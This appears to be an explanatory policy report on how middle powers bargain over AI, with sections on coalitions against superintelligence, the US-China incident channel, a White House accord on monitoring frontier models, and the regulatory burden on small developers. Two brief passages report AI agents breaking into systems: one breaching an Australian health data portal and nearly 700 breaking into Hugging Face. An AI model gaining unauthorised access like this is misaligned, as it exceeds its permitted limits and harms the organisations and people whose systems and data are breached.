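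Each of these suppliers comes close to having a veto, but using it would also hurt the supplier. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's exports, ASML would lose its customers and Europe might lose access to American processors and cloud services. American rules also apply to some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. Brookings advises middle powers not to use these supplies to apply pressure, because this would invite a confrontation. It sees mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on both sides.

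Smaller states and companies can also use money and energy to get good terms. The United Arab Emirates became the first international partner in Stargate, an American programme to build AI data centres, and used its capital, energy and location to get access to advanced models.

A large market gives its government some influence over sellers. Public authorities in the European Union buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, and access to the European market has already changed how American technology companies behave. But a buyer has little leverage if it can't do without the product. Chinese companies offer models that users can download and run at low cost, which gives many countries a usable alternative. The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?* suggests that more countries may switch to these models if the United States forces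 everyone to pick a side.

Talent is harder to hold on to. Few people can advance the most capable AI systems, so a country with such people has something others want. But in 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a British AI company, for more than $500 million. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes this as a major strategic loss for the United Kingdom and recommends that governments have the power to block such sales.

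### Four strategies for middle powers

Chatham House describes four strategies for middle powers. They affect a state's bargaining position in different ways.

| Strategy | Example | Effect on fallbacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise in something others need | Netherlands, Taiwan | Makes a breakdown worse for the other side | Heavy investment in a niche that may lose its value |
| Align with one superpower | United Arab Emirates | Can leave the state with less if its partner withdraws | Less freedom, and no access to the rival bloc's technology |
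| Share resources with other states | European Union | Improves what the group can do without a superpower | Members must trust one another and keep their promises |
| Hedge by using several suppliers | Japan, Singapore | Gives the state something to use if one supplier cuts it off | Higher costs, and suspicion from all sides |

A state that aligns itself with a partner has most of its leverage before it signs. Afterwards, its data, staff and public services come to depend on the partner's systems, so leaving gets harder. Chatham House therefore advises states to get written guarantees of access before signing, including the conditions under which either side may suspend the arrangement. It also advises them to keep enough technical staff to be able to leave.

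Hedging by keeping a second AI system ready may or may not improve the terms a state gets. Suppose access to American AI is worth 100 a year to a country, which would have only 20 without it. If the country and its supplier split the surplus of 80 equally, the country gets 60. A second system would cost 10 a year but raise what the country has without American AI from 20 to 50. An equal split would then give the country 75, or 65 after it pays for the second system.

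But if the second system works only as an outside option, the supplier can ignore it, because 50 is less than the 60 the country was already getting. The country would then be paying 10 a year only for insurance, which is worthwhile if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above one in three.

Bargaining as a group helps most when a supplier can replace one member with another. A cloud company can easily do without any one small country's business, so small buyers have a lot to gain from buying together. The Netherlands and Taiwan each control something nobody else can supply, so they could lose by negotiating as one party, as the joint-bargaining paradox suggests.

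Brookings proposes that governments commit a fixed share of their purchasing to suppliers within the group, and that members get access to shared computers and models in proportion to what they contribute. Large funding decisions would need a supermajority, so that no member could dominate the others or block a decision alone. Brookings compares two earlier European projects, Airbus and Gaia-X. Airbus had its own balance sheet, binding orders from airlines, and clear responsibility for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X, a plan for shared European cloud infrastructure, had little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for, and it never produced a competitor to the big American companies.

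Technology agreements between middle powers are rising rapidly, according to early results from a new database reported in the Quincy Institute's *Workarounding while the international order fractures*. But the number of agreements doesn't show how much bargaining power they create. The columnist Gideon Rachman is doubtful in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), arguing that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that AI will make this worse.

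### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

A far more ambitious proposal would have middle powers use trade to restrain the superpowers and stop anyone from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. Its designers argue that middle powers can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop one alone. If nobody stops the race, they may have to ally with a superpower and hope that it still respects their independence after it wins.

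Members would sign a binding agreement that restricts exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If a country crossed an agreed red line in its AI research, all members would respond together. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, the agreement would treat dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and recognise a right to self-defence.

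The agreement would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. This threshold protects countries that sign early. Suppose ten similar countries want the superpowers to hold back. Members would lose a total of 12 to retaliation, shared equally among them. Their pressure works only if at least six take part, and then each of the ten countries gains 3. Without a threshold, the first country to sign could lose 12 and achieve nothing. If the agreement takes effect only after six countries sign, early signatories lose nothing before then. Once it takes effect with six members, each loses 2 to retaliation and gains 3.

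A threshold also lets countries see who else is willing to act before any of them has to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, could take effect only after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it. Small signatories therefore knew that three of the strongest states would be bound as well. The middle-power proposal can't offer this assurance, because it doesn't assume that any superpower will join at the start.

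Setting thresholds for both GDP and population affects which countries have bargaining power. The European Union and Japan together have a little over 20% of world GDP at market exchange rates, but only about 7% of the world's population. India alone could bring them over the population threshold. Without India, they would need about five populous countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh. India could therefore ask for a lot in return for its signature.

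Neither measure captures how much pressure the coalition could exert. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a coalition just over the threshold could have a smaller economy than one of the countries it wants to restrain. A coalition with the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could seriously disrupt the supply of AI chips, but the agreement could take effect without them. A third condition, requiring members to account for a minimum share of critical chip supplies, would protect early members better, but it would let a few suppliers block the agreement by refusing to join.

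### Free-riding, retaliation and separate deals

In the ten-country example, the threshold doesn't stop countries from hoping that others will do the work. Once six have joined, a seventh gains 3 by staying out but only about 1.3 by joining, because it would bear its share of the retaliation. To make joining the better choice, the coalition would have to impose trade restrictions that reduce an outsider's gain by more than about 1.7.

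Those restrictions work best after the coalition has grown large. A small group that stops trading with the United States and China mainly hurts itself, but staying out of a group with half the world economy would be costly. The designers expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows, and think one superpower might eventually join to put pressure on the other. That could happen, but the period just after the agreement takes effect is the hardest.

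A superpower could also offer one member a separate deal. If exactly six countries have joined and each gains 1, it can offer one of them slightly more than 1 to leave. The group's pressure then stops working, and the other five lose their gains. A critic of the proposal pointed out that the United States can pressure members one at a time, even if they plan to share the cost of retaliation. One of the designers agreed that the first version hadn't dealt with this and suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave.

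In the example, a penalty of 4 would raise the price of a defection from 1 to 5. But the remaining five members would have to impose it after their coalition had stopped working, when they might prefer to seek their own deals. Spare members would be better protection, because with eight members, a superpower would have to win over three before the coalition's pressure failed.

The United States could retaliate even against the modest cooperation that Brookings recommends, for example by attaching conditions to sales of advanced chips, tightening the terms of cloud contracts or using security relationships to discourage members. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperates on AI supply chains. According to the draft, recipients couldn't combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations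 conflicted with Washington's. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter. The immediate target was probably the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July, but the wording could also cover a group of middle powers.

Many states seem to prefer good relations with both superpowers. According to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, Pax Silica has 26 signatories and China's organisation has 37 members. Kazakhstan belongs to both. Australia and Singapore signed a Pax Silica declaration in November 2026. Within days, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety, and Singapore promoted its practical cooperation with Beijing. Such countries might support common safety standards but seem unlikely to join an economic blockade of both superpowers.

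Economic pressure might also fail if American or Chinese leaders believed superintelligence was only a few years away, because they might accept enormous economic losses to get there first. The plan includes the right to self-defence partly for this reason, but a military threat from middle powers would often be hard to believe because both superpowers have nuclear weapons. The designers also admit that the plan needs governments that see superintelligence as a threat to their country's existence. A government with weaker reasons for joining would probably take the separate deal.

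### Paying for restraint

Countries can also make restraint more attractive by compensating states for it. Suppose a state expects to gain 20 by developing advanced AI freely, and values the extra safety of a joint halt at 8. To be no worse off under the halt, it needs money or access to other countries' AI worth at least 12. If it thinks there is a 25% chance that it will never receive this compensation, the others have to promise at least 16.

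The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a bargain of this kind. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, and almost every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, while North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested one. The treaty also can't explain all of the restraint, since many countries had allies who promised to defend them or found nuclear weapons too expensive.

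The treaty has done less to make the five nuclear powers it recognises keep their side of the bargain, and all five still have their weapons. In 1995, the parties extended it indefinitely, so the other members can no longer threaten to let it expire if disarmament stalls.

Benefits can also stop after a state has made concessions. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for gradual relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and in August 2025 Germany, France and Britain started the process that restored United Nations sanctions because they considered Iran in breach. Each side blames the other, but a small state considering a similar bargain over AI would want much of its benefit early.

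Proposed AI agreements differ in how much they promise. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) has an article that commits states only to collaborating on measures to share the benefits of safe AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous AI development while preserving access to safe applications. The researchers work at MIRI, which envisions the United States and China joining the agreement early.

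Under MIRI's proposed agreement, members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes. Wealthier members would give lower-income members technical assistance and pay part of their costs. This matters because small states start with less intelligence infrastructure, and monitoring other countries' AI research costs them more relative to their economies. The founding members would also do much of the early monitoring, when it is most expensive.

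MIRI combines these benefits with penalties for staying out, including import bans on AI services and loss of access to chips. Such penalties would leave a small state worse off if it refused to sign, even if it never intended to build superintelligence, so its signature would be weaker evidence that the terms were fair. MIRI responds that every state outside the agreement creates a risk, because companies and researchers could move forbidden work there.

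The location of the computers also matters. If a small state only has remote access to a cluster in another country, the owner can cut it off during a dispute. Chips on its own territory give it a more secure benefit, but it could also use them for prohibited work. MIRI's plan allows members to keep chips in their own clusters under inspection, which is a reasonable compromise if the inspections are reliable.

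The contribution-for-access rule that Brookings favours wouldn't help the poorest states much. It rewards countries that bring money, technology, energy, data or market access, but some of the countries with the most to gain from shared AI have little of these to offer.

### What the United States and China agreed

On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost the same except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

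No other country took part. A few days earlier, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union had signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but neither the United States nor China signed. The 22 leaders called for mandatory testing of the most capable models, for governments to report serious incidents to one another, and for the United Nations to consider a body that could set standards and check compliance.

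The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) objects that a channel between two governments doesn't verify anything, set common standards or include anyone else. The economist Alicia García Herrero argues in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) that neither the US nor China intends to slow down and that the rest of the world isn't part of the conversation.

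Other countries could still benefit if the channel prevents an accident from turning into a conflict. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may be close to the most the current relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thought the dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks. Including dozens of countries from the start might have produced no results.

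An alert channel between the United States and China would not warn other countries. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for an alert would be an agent that gains unauthorised access to systems in either of the two countries. Australia, which has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, would have to rely on some other arrangement to get a warning.

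There were still few details in November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that public statements didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

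Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent called this very important, but Rachman wrote that the leaders had agreed nothing significant at their summit with Russia's President Putin. Trump and Xi planned to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

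The rivalry between the US and China was already affecting other countries. On 16 November, the US government announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that suppliers now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. A Malaysian data centre company may therefore face a delay that an American competitor in Malaysia does not.

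### Six companies at the White House

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page White House accord on "super intelligence". Under the accord, companies that develop and deploy the most capable models should monitor what the models can do and prevent them from hacking into other systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. An internal team checks these controls, an independent auditor assesses them, and a committee of the company's board oversees the process.

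Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Supporters can reply that outside audits are better than no audits, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for standards across the industry.

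Executives from Microsoft, Amazon, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but didn't sign the accord. These companies are huge, so staying out isn't in itself a sign of weakness. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, which may matter more to smaller developers than the accord itself. Governments could later turn those standards into law, and smaller companies would then have to follow rules that six of their largest competitors had helped to write.

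### Do these rules burden smaller developers?

The accord doesn't require anything from companies that haven't signed it. If a law later applied the same controls to every company, smaller ones would pay a larger share of their revenue to comply. If an outside audit and the staff to support it cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion, but 25% for one that earns $20 million. A start-up with three directors would also struggle to form an independent board committee.

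The European Union's privacy law offers some evidence of this effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, after the law took effect in 2018. In the short run, websites used 15% fewer suppliers and were more likely to drop small ones. The market also became 17% more concentrated. The law covered companies of almost every size, so the study doesn't show what happens when lawmakers exempt small companies.

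Lawmakers often make exceptions for smaller companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with very large amounts of computing power. The European Union's AI Act sets lower maximum fines for small companies. Rules like these may even give a small developer an advantage, because its large competitors have costs that it doesn't.

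Some critics suspect that large developers promote safety rules to keep competitors out. The Indian Express cites a Chinese outlet affiliated with state television that accused Anthropic of using safety to control rule-making and restrict China's open models. Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute, since such restrictions could help Anthropic and hurt Chinese developers.

Rules on large developers can also protect smaller companies from harm. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a much smaller company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had a strong interest in better controls at OpenAI, whether or not they would also have applied to Hugging Face's own work.

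A complete exemption for small developers would also be risky. As training methods improve, a company with little revenue may be able to build a dangerous model. MIRI also warns that less cautious companies can undercut those that spend money on safety. Lawmakers could instead base the duties on what a model can do and help small companies pay for the audits. That would cost public money, and small developers would still need a say in which tests the auditors use.
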